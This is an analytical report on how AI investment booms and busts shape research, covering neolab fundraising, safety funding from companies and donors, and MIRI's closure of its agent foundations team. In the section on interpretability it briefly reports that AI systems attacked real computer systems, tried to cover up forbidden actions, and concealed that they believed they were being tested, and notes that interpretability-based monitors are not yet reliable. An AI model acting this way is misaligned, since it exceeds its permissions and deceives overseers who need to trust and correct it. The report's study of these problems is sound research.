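It is not clear that investors caused this. Tinker appeared only three months after the first round, so Murati may have planned to sell products all along. But the company was seeking more money for much of this period, and products make that easier. In late 2025 it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion. By September 2026 it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina,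 2026). *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported on 6 November that the company was still preparing the round and that a third of its team had left.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%. This left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares fell further. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that an index of them lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

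When public share prices fall, investors expect less from a startup's future stock market listing, and pension funds may commit less to new venture funds. Many neolabs also depend on Nvidia as an investor, so if a slump in AI led Nvidia to invest less, many could lose the same backer at once.

So far, large first rounds have continued. Noeri announced its $110 million eleven days after the worst day of the fall, and Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion in early December. Marlowe, which builds data centres and does not count as a neolab, raised $277 million in between.

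Weekly totals are too erratic to show a trend. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 39 notable US deals worth $10.2 billion for the week to 12 September, before the fall. It lists 27 worth $4 billion for the week to 14 November and 30 worth $9.5 billion for the week to 5 December. A single round the size of Discovery Loop's would make up about an eighth of that last total.

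These announcements also lag behind investors' decisions, because investors usually agree terms weeks or months before a company announces a round. Some of the November and December deals may therefore reflect how investors felt in September. Founders as prominent as Dean would probably find money in most markets. The lower valuation that Thinking Machines was discussing can't be an effect of the fall, since the talks at $40 billion began two months before it.

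The last downturn in venture funding unfolded over about two years, so one month of data after a fall in share prices is very weak evidence of whether venture funding will fall this time.

### How to tell whether neolabs keep exploring

If venture funding does become scarce, the clearest early evidence will be how many neolabs raise a second round. If all 40 or so need new money within a few years and each has a 90% chance of raising it, about 36 will succeed. If the chance falls to 50%, about 20 will. A difference that large would be visible in public announcements.

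Some labs, however, will fail because their ideas did not work, not because of the market. One way to separate these causes would be to compare labs that raised money shortly before November 2026 with similar labs that ran short of it soon afterwards, much as the study of recessions and patents compared startups. If the second group cuts its research much more sharply, the shortage of money is a likely cause, although labs that raised money early may have been stronger to begin with.

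A lab can also survive by giving up exploration. Outsiders could watch whether it keeps its original research bet, starts hiring more salespeople than researchers, or drops its own approach to fine-tune standard language models. The share of computing power that goes to work with no planned product would be better evidence, but labs rarely publish it.

Radical's middle scenario for a neolab, between becoming a leading company and collapsing, is that a larger company absorbs its people and technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024, hiring its team and licensing its technology. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed a similar $6 billion deal with the coding lab Poolside, according to *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), published by the technology blog The CODEW. In such a deal, investors may recover their money and the researchers may keep working even if the project that brought them together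 ends. To find out whether it has ended, somebody would have to check what the researchers are working on a year or two later.

New labs may matter more than surviving ones, as new companies did in the patent data from recessions. Counting first funding rounds for labs with no product or customers would show whether the same thing is happening in AI. The count should exclude the most famous founders, because investors who still fund Jeff Dean may have stopped funding unknown researchers with equally unusual ideas.

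## How do funding booms and busts reach AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving people or pursuing goals their developers never intended. The field has almost certainly received more money during the current boom. Unfashionable safety research has probably also received more money, but a smaller share of the total.

Little of the money for AI safety research is venture capital. AI companies pay for safety research from their general budgets, and donors support most of the nonprofits and independent researchers. Venture funds back a small number of safety startups.

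### Safety research inside AI companies

A company has a commercial reason to pay for research that makes its models more reliable or prevents an embarrassing incident. It has much less reason to pay for mathematical theory that might help with some future system. In October 2026 Anthropic set up a fund to give away some of its shares. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company explained that its safety and interpretability research would stay in-house because it has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. (Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer.)

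Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and working out how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

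One of the team's reasons is that translating a model's internal activity into text is going well, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been hard. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also has reasons to see the work as urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

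*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the methods that worked. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. One copy of the model turns a list into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is accurate. In checks before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

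The training did not reward readable or truthful descriptions, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the method would produce any. The research was fairly exploratory, though it soon had a practical use.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly and measuring progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. That two rival companies reached the same conclusion is some evidence that the science drove the change. But the teams follow each other's work and both companies sell AI models, which could also explain it.

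The boom probably influenced Anthropic's decision even if nobody asked the team to be more profitable. As more people use more capable models, more incidents need investigating, which leaves less time for research that might be useful in ten years.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to work on the long-term problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI was raising money easily at the time, so competition with products for scarce chips explains the shortage better than a lack of funds does.

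### Safety companies with venture funding

Investors put about $369 million into 20 "AI safety" deals in 2024 and $626 million into 25 deals in 2025, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* The publisher, which sells market reports, counts security products as AI safety, so the amount that went to research was smaller. The average deal grew from $18 million to $25 million, but the median fell from $18 million to $9 million, so a few large rounds account for much of the growth.

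Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, has raised $207 million in three rounds. It planned from the beginning to sell its research. When it raised its first $7 million, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described tools that would help developers find faults in their AI systems by looking inside them. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic and launched Ember, a platform that gives customers direct access to what a model's neurons represent, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised it.

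When Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, it was already offering to shape models as well as inspect them. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for training and monitoring models, and reports that the company used interpretability to halve a language model's false statements. Goodfire also searches biological models for knowledge that scientists don't yet have, and says it has found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease.

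Goodfire still publishes basic research. Many researchers believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons very hard to understand. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that these researchers misread the main evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data.

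If Cammarata is right, full understanding may be more achievable than the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought when they moved away from it. Goodfire, a venture-funded company, was supporting exploratory work in a direction that much larger companies had partly left. However, it has a commercial interest in neurons being readable, and one essay doesn't show how much of its money goes to basic research.

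Conjecture moved further from its original research. Connor Leahy and two co-founders started the London company in 2022. Its researchers worked on interpretability and on theories of what language models are, including one that treats a model as a simulator that can play many different characters. Conjecture planned from the start to pay for its research by selling products. In 2023 it offered Verbalize, a speech transcription tool, and its research shifted to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow.

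The main difference may be what customers would pay for. Companies will buy tools for inspecting their models, so Goodfire could sell something close to its research. A theory of language models has no obvious buyer, so Conjecture had to sell something else, which takes staff time away from the theory. Timing may also matter, since Conjecture started as venture funding was falling and Goodfire grew during a boom. There is no public evidence that Conjecture's investors asked for the change, and two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

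Venture funding can also affect research it doesn't pay for. Goodfire says its staff left nonprofits they had founded and put academic careers on hold to join. Their move benefits interpretability but may set back whatever they would otherwise have studied.

### Donors and the FTX collapse

Donors can fund research that has no commercial market, but many of the largest safety donors hold their wealth in assets with volatile prices. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has also invested in cryptocurrency and AI companies.

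A fall in a donor's wealth can cause a much larger fall in new grants. Suppose a donor with $10 billion in shares gives away 5% a year, or $500 million, and has already promised $300 million of this to existing grantees. That leaves $200 million for new grants. If the shares lose 30% of their value, 5% is only $350 million, which leaves $50 million for new grants, a fall of 75%. A researcher with an unusual idea and no previous funding depends entirely on the money for new grants, much as a new startup depends on the money left for new investments when venture investors concentrate on companies they have already funded.

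The FTX Future Fund was a much more extreme case. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022 and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November, the day before FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants.

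Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because of those promises. Others had received the money but had to consider returning it, since it might belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related organisations, later agreed to repay $26.8 million.

Open Philanthropy and SFF offered emergency funding to affected grantees. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in this area for a time, then raised its standards for grants. Conjecture was affected too, because Bankman-Fried was one of its early investors.

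FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of safety research, but it is an imperfect natural experiment because other things changed at the same time. The share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell by 64% in 2022, which reduced Moskovitz's wealth. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and brought safety research far more attention. The episode clearly shows how dependence on one donor can hurt grantees, but not how much research the field lost overall.

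Donations don't always follow the market. SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, while investment in AI companies more than tripled. Its total rose to $64 million in 2026, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of that year's main round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Tallinn contributed about $34 million, roughly what SFF had given the year before.

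The Long-Term Future Fund even shrank during the boom. It made 100–200 mostly small grants a year until 2024, worth $5–6 million in total, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. It closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed this partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

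### Donations from AI company staff

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could eventually produce far more money than all these donors combined. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, which would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95.

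Anthropic's own fund for public benefit holds more shares, bringing the total to about $156 billion. The company's seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can change their minds.

Very little of this money has reached anybody yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They may also place shares in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

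It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours global health as well as AI safety. Pollard mentions animal welfare charities that hope for a share. Anthropic's main example of how its own fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If 1% of the employees' shares and the company's match went to safety, that would be about $760 million.

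The estimate of $156 billion depends heavily on the share price, and it had fallen to about $144 billion within days. Each $1 change in the share price changes the estimate by about $1.6 billion, nearly three times what the main safety donors gave to the whole field in 2025.

These donations would also make the field depend more on how well AI companies do. In 2022, a cryptocurrency crash ruined one donor while AI companies kept growing. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give at the same time as companies might cut their safety budgets and safety startups might struggle to raise money.

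### How much money safety research receives

The table uses Manifund's estimates of donations. Several of the 2026 figures are targets, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The table leaves out companies' own research and most government funding.

| Funder | 2025 ($ millions) | Expected 2026 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
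| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1 | 4 |
| Eight others | at least 61 | 334 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

Donations may therefore have more than tripled in a year, but the increase is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. By mid-October its public database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds behind the 2025 figure. Three other announced grants, one covering two years, add about $240 million, for a total of roughly $527 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November.

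Totals for earlier years are less complete. Manifund's Trace database has recorded $3.5 billion in safety funding since 2007. Longview's giving more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while SFF's fell slightly, so no single funder's giving reliably shows how funding for the whole field is changing.

The next table compares safety funding with the wider boom, using Crunchbase's worldwide funding totals for AI companies reported in *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026).

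| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI companies | $65bn | $114bn | $211bn |
| SFF grants | $33m | $41m | $35m |
| SFF grants per $1m of AI investment | $508 | $360 | $166 |
| Venture deals in "AI safety" | – | $369m | $626m |
| Safety deals per $1m of AI investment | – | $3,237 | $2,967 |

SFF's giving fell by two thirds relative to AI investment, but venture deals in safety grew almost as fast as AI investment. In 2025, giving by the donors in the first table equalled about 0.27% of investment in AI companies. Their expected giving for 2026 is about 0.37% of the CB Insights investment total for the first nine months, or 0.28% using the lower figure for Coefficient Giving. Both percentages will fall when the last quarter's investment is added. So there is no clear sign that safety donations as a whole have grown more slowly than AI investment since 2025.

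### Is there less unfashionable safety research?

There is no public total for funding of unfashionable safety research alone. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, but that figure combines experiments on current models, protection against hackers and training courses for newcomers.

Grant sizes suggest that established organisations and applied work received much of the new money. Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a nonprofit growing from 15 to more than 30 researchers, who study problems such as robustness and deception.

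By contrast, a new fund for corrigibility research, the study of how to build AI systems that accept correction, gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

Small grants still exist, but many now help people enter AI safety. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in the field, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. About $5.7 million went to 95 people changing careers, and the other grants averaged about $3,000. Few of these grants could support someone working on a difficult theory for several years.

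Unfashionable research could still have grown while its share shrank. If it received 10% of donations in 2025 and 5% in 2026, its funding would have risen from $57 million to $93 million. Its funding would have fallen only if its share had dropped below about 3%. That is possible but would be a very sharp change in one year, especially as new funders of theoretical work have appeared. One of them, ILIAD, supports research on the foundations of AI alignment by people with or without academic posts, though it doesn't publish its grant sizes.

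But more money doesn't necessarily mean more research. If higher salaries at companies doubled the cost of supporting a theorist, $93 million would pay for less work than $57 million had. Some theorists will accept much less than a company would pay, but a funder who wants to attract new ones has to compete with companies' offers.

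## What happened to agent foundations?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, meant to support the alignment of advanced AI. For about a decade its main centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that runs on donations. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, during a boom in AI investment and while it had enough in reserve for about two years of spending. The best-supported explanation is that its leaders no longer expected the work to produce useful results before AI became much smarter than people. A nonprofit has no shares to sell to venture funds, so a venture boom could affect the team only indirectly.

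### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction is a good example of work in agent foundations. Suppose a computer is about to print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but hasn't worked through it is uncertain about the answer, and can reduce that uncertainty only by thinking more, not by observing the world. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to assign probabilities to mathematical statements in this situation.

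Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about a digit that a reasoner hasn't yet computed. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so if the digit is odd, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is odd as that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

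Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, traders buy and sell, and the prices change. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit them. (Efficient means that the time a trader needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

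Many sensible properties follow from this one condition. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time, forever. The price of every statement must therefore settle down. Or suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits. A trader who sells one share in each collects 15 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. The price has to move toward 10 cents, unless somebody finds an efficient way to predict the digits. (The full proofs also limit how much the trader bets at once, so that its losses stay bounded.)

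The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such prices. It lists every efficient trader and combines them into one trading firm, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can lose at most $2, although it contains infinitely many traders. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's trades would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so prices that stop the firm from exploiting it stop every trader.

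This works only in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. They also prove that no program can compute in advance how long it will take. Such a program would set deadlines by which the price of any provable statement must pass 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on. The price of a statement with no proof would eventually miss a deadline, so the program could be used to distinguish provable statements from unprovable ones, which is known to be impossible.

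### Why it might matter, and why nobody would buy it

An AI system that can rewrite itself has to judge whether its next version will reason well. If it requires a mathematical proof, it is limited by the logician Kurt Gödel's result that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. The system could then approve only successors whose reasoning is weaker than its own. A logical inductor assigns probabilities instead of requiring proof, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Even if it now gives a statement a low probability, it gives the statement a high probability on the assumption that it will later consider it likely.

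The result might also help an AI system learn what people want. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A system that assumes the player reasons perfectly would conclude that the player wanted to lose. The system needs a model of people who know the rules but can't work out everything that follows from them, and logical induction provides an idealised one. MIRI was "cautiously optimistic" that the framework would help with alignment, but did not claim it solved any alignment problem.

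None of this gives a company much to sell. The algorithm is far too slow to run, so it can't make a chatbot more accurate. The theorems are public, so a company that paid for them would have no advantage over its rivals. Any benefit would come once AI systems are powerful enough for their self-trust to matter, and it would go to everybody. Goodfire can sell tools for inspecting today's models, but this research has no comparable product.

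The research was exploratory. MIRI already had simple methods for recognising patterns in what is provable and others for learning statistical patterns, such as the frequency of digits, but it was surprised to find that the two kinds seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found the new condition while trying to combine them, and MIRI released the paper about six months after it first spoke about the problem.

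### From the turn to mathematics to the closure

MIRI has changed direction many times. The table follows the history in its 2024 strategy update, where MIRI says agent foundations was its main focus for only about four years.

| Period | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible |
| About 2003 onward | Making such AI safe |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning |
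| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan, with small-scale research |
| 2023 onward | Policy and public communication |

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for turning to mathematics. It thought it had an advantage in this work, while Oxford and Cambridge could do public outreach with more prestige. Mathematicians could also take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft within hours. Research was also cheap, at about $5,000 for a small workshop, although MIRI described itself as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring.

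One of the people behind the change gave a simpler reason in Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, saying that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will". According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI produced about as much public technical research that year as in all its earlier years combined.

By 2017 MIRI no longer treated agent foundations as its top priority, more than five years before ChatGPT and the funding boom that followed. The engineering research that replaced it did not last either. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the engineering programme had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. Its team stayed the same size in 2021–2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

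MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI research. Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

### Did MIRI run out of money?

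MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) shows that MIRI started the year it closed its agent foundations team with nearly $20 million.

| $ millions | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and cash donations | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Investment income | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Spending on research | 5.10 | 3.25 |
| Spending on outreach | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Total spending | 7.08 | 6.48 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 19.66 | 15.24 |
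| Part of those assets free of donors' restrictions | 10.65 | 8.99 |

Donors had reserved almost all of the restricted money for later years, so MIRI couldn't spend it right away. Even so, the unrestricted $10.65 million would have covered a year and a half of spending at the 2023 rate. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) expected its reserves to last just over two years, more than it usually had when it asked for donations. It had not held a fundraiser since 2019.

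Money may still have played a minor part. MIRI was spending over $4 million a year more than it received, and couldn't do that indefinitely. It thought its new strategy might attract donors more easily than alignment research had, or less easily. But its outreach spending nearly doubled in the year the team left, so it could still pay for work it believed in.

MIRI's leaders also considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided that separation made more sense. A shortage of cash would have been a reason to accept this arrangement, since other people would have paid for the team's work.

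MIRI later received large donations, but by then it had mostly left technical research. Its net assets had fallen to $12.4 million by the end of 2025, according to its *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*. Its December fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including matching money, against a $6 million target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

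MIRI's income follows booms in donors' assets to some extent. It relied for years on large gifts from 2020 and 2021, and it reports that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have given substantially in boom years. Such gifts probably helped keep the agent foundations team going, and the reserves from 2020 and 2021 had not run out when the team closed.

### Slow progress and short deadlines

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had originally sponsored the team. According to MIRI's announcement, the team closed because, as AI advanced quickly, they became more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

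Slow progress in agent foundations is hard to separate from fast progress in AI. Suppose a theory needs another twenty years. It will be ready in time if advanced AI is thirty years away, but too late if AI is nine years away, even if the researchers make exactly the progress they expected.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The median forecast was nine years and the mean was 14.6, though one person said 52. Someone who expected AGI in 52 years could reasonably see agent foundations as a good investment, while a colleague who had the same opinion of the research but expected AGI sooner saw it as hopeless.

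MIRI also wrote in December 2024 that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Secrecy may have been partly to blame. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a member of the team, described feeling burned out by highly secretive work there. Demski thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, though some at MIRI disagreed.

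Short deadlines only partly explain the closure. One reader asked why an organisation that wants to halt AI development wouldn't fund research to use the extra time. If a halt lasted fifty years, slow theoretical work would be much more valuable. MIRI's strategy update gives a partial answer. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people that would produce. On that view, today's theorists might fail even with plenty of time.

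MIRI also thought Yudkowsky's time could now do more good in policy work than in research, because the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

The AI boom may have made agent foundations less attractive, even without budget cuts, by shortening the time people expected to have before advanced AI arrives. Investors' money helped to build GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. If people expect to have less time, long-term safety research looks less worthwhile, even to those who care only about safety. But the evidence for this effect is one organisation's account of its reasons, and MIRI's first move away from agent foundations, in 2017, can't have been a reaction to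 these models.

### Did companies hire the researchers away?

The record contains no sign that the researchers left on their own before MIRI ended the team's employment. By 8 August 2024, Demski had been out of work for a little over a month, and had spent much of the first half of the year dealing with the decision about the team, then applying for grants and looking for a job. Without a grant, Demski set up a Patreon page to collect regular payments from supporters and kept working on agent foundations.

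Competition for researchers could have done harm earlier by keeping new theorists from joining. In 2013 MIRI complained that very few people had the knowledge and ability to do some kinds of research it wanted to pay for. Company salaries have risen enormously since then. But MIRI didn't try to expand the team in 2021–2022, so the team's constant size in those years doesn't show whether suitable people were available.

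### Who does the work now?

A few independent researchers and groups continue the work, mostly on short-term donations. MIRI (2025) reported that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" at the end of 2025. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired researchers for a related programme, which uses the mathematics of learning theory to study safe agents.

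The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* is the clearest record of the funding. It lists the grants that the fund's evaluators recommended to Jaan Tallinn in 2025, some of which would have paid for work in 2026.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), two grants | $244,000 |
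| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $128,000 |
| Total | $1,795,000 |

This is about 5% of the $34.3 million that the evaluators recommended for all causes, but the boundary of the field is vague. Including PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, would raise the share to 8%, though nearly all of its $1 million depended on matching donations from others. MIRI alone was due $1.6 million, almost as much as the seven recipients together, and most of that was also matching money.

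Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were evaluators on the main panel of six, which gave 4.7% of its recommendations to the seven recipients. The panel of three that focused on freedom gave 5.4%. The published figures don't show how any individual voted, but the main panel was at least willing to fund this kind of work, and half of the Eisenstat grant went through MIRI. Soares and Bourgon could have believed that the field deserved some money without wanting to run a team in it.

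AFFINE also works on agent foundations, but MIRI did not create it. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski among the mentors, and it scheduled a second for January. The organisers also want to run a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that could support several research groups. In a funding request, AFFINE asked for money to run the next event and to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while they planned it.

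AFFINE's seminar trains people and helps them meet, much as CIFAR's summer school did for neural networks. But most of CIFAR's early members had university posts to return to. A fellow who leaves the seminar with a good idea still needs someone to pay for several years of work on it.

A reader who had been advising the departing team saw one advantage in the split, which was that outside MIRI the researchers could raise their own money and choose their own problems without depending on an organisation that had lost hope in their work. In the summer of 2024 the adviser reported that the researchers hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Another reader thought they didn't need an agenda and would do better to start with a loose organisation to handle the administration.

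### Is the research worth paying for?

Demski argues for agent foundations on the grounds that researchers don't yet understand concepts such as human values well enough to know what to build, and considers this the main obstacle to progress in AI safety. AFFINE similarly sees "gaping holes in our understanding" that work on today's clearly defined problems won't fill. If this is right, funders who ask for measurable progress will systematically miss the most important work, because researchers can't measure progress on questions they can't yet state.

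The same argument makes the field very hard to evaluate. If its supporters would expect a lack of visible results, outsiders can't tell ten unproductive years from ten years of necessary groundwork. "Logical Induction" is a little easier to evaluate because it set out explicit criteria. It collected requirements that other researchers had proposed over several decades, such as good calibration, and proved that its algorithm meets many of them, but this did not make any AI system safer.

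Supporters of agent foundations can point to Ray Solomonoff's work as a precedent. In the 1960s he described an ideal way to predict sequences of observations, which no computer can carry out in full. MIRI credits it with inspiring practical methods that combine many predictors, and hoped that logical induction would do the same for mathematical uncertainty. But this hope is based on one successful theory, and there may be many others that led nowhere.

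A common doubt is whether agent foundations applies to the AI that companies build. The field describes ideal reasoners, while a language model is a large network shaped by training and may not behave much like an ideal reasoner. Supporters could reply that training tends to push capable systems toward coherent reasoning, but it is an open question whether they get close enough for the theorems to be useful.

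MIRI's leaders are among the field's sternest critics, but they criticize nearly all alignment research. Their strategy update describes the wider field as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties". The announcement of the team's closure calls some of its work "stellar" and describes the effort as a true attempt. The leaders did not conclude that money should move from agent foundations to areas such as interpretability.

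Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new strategy and added a note to the update arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards, and to run more experiments. Regulators would then have had a use for the theory, but the team would have worked on different questions.

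### Could theorem-proving AI make it cheaper?

AI systems can probably reduce the cost of part of this research. *Logical Induction* is well over a hundred pages long, much of it proofs, and AI agents have since proved much harder theorems, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. But that problem had already been stated precisely. In 2013 MIRI distinguished such "math problems" from "philosophy problems", which are so confusing that nobody can state them clearly, and hoped to turn philosophy problems into math problems. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle to solving logical uncertainty was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution.

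Suppose a theorist spends 60% of their time looking for the right definitions and 40% proving theorems about them. If AI made the proofs instant, each result would still take 60% as long as before. The theorist could save more time if quick proofs also helped them discard bad definitions sooner. None of the researchers who left MIRI has published a measurement of either effect, although Demski was interested in using AI to speed up safety research.

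The adviser to the departing team had at first opposed the closure. The adviser thought there might be a period when AI systems can do much of the research but are not yet dangerous, and that the field should have its problems ready by then. Soares and Yudkowsky saw fast progress in AI as a reason to stop, while the adviser saw it as a reason to keep a few people working on the questions. Which view is right depends largely on how long such a period would last and whether AI systems can help with the confusing part of the work as well as the proofs.

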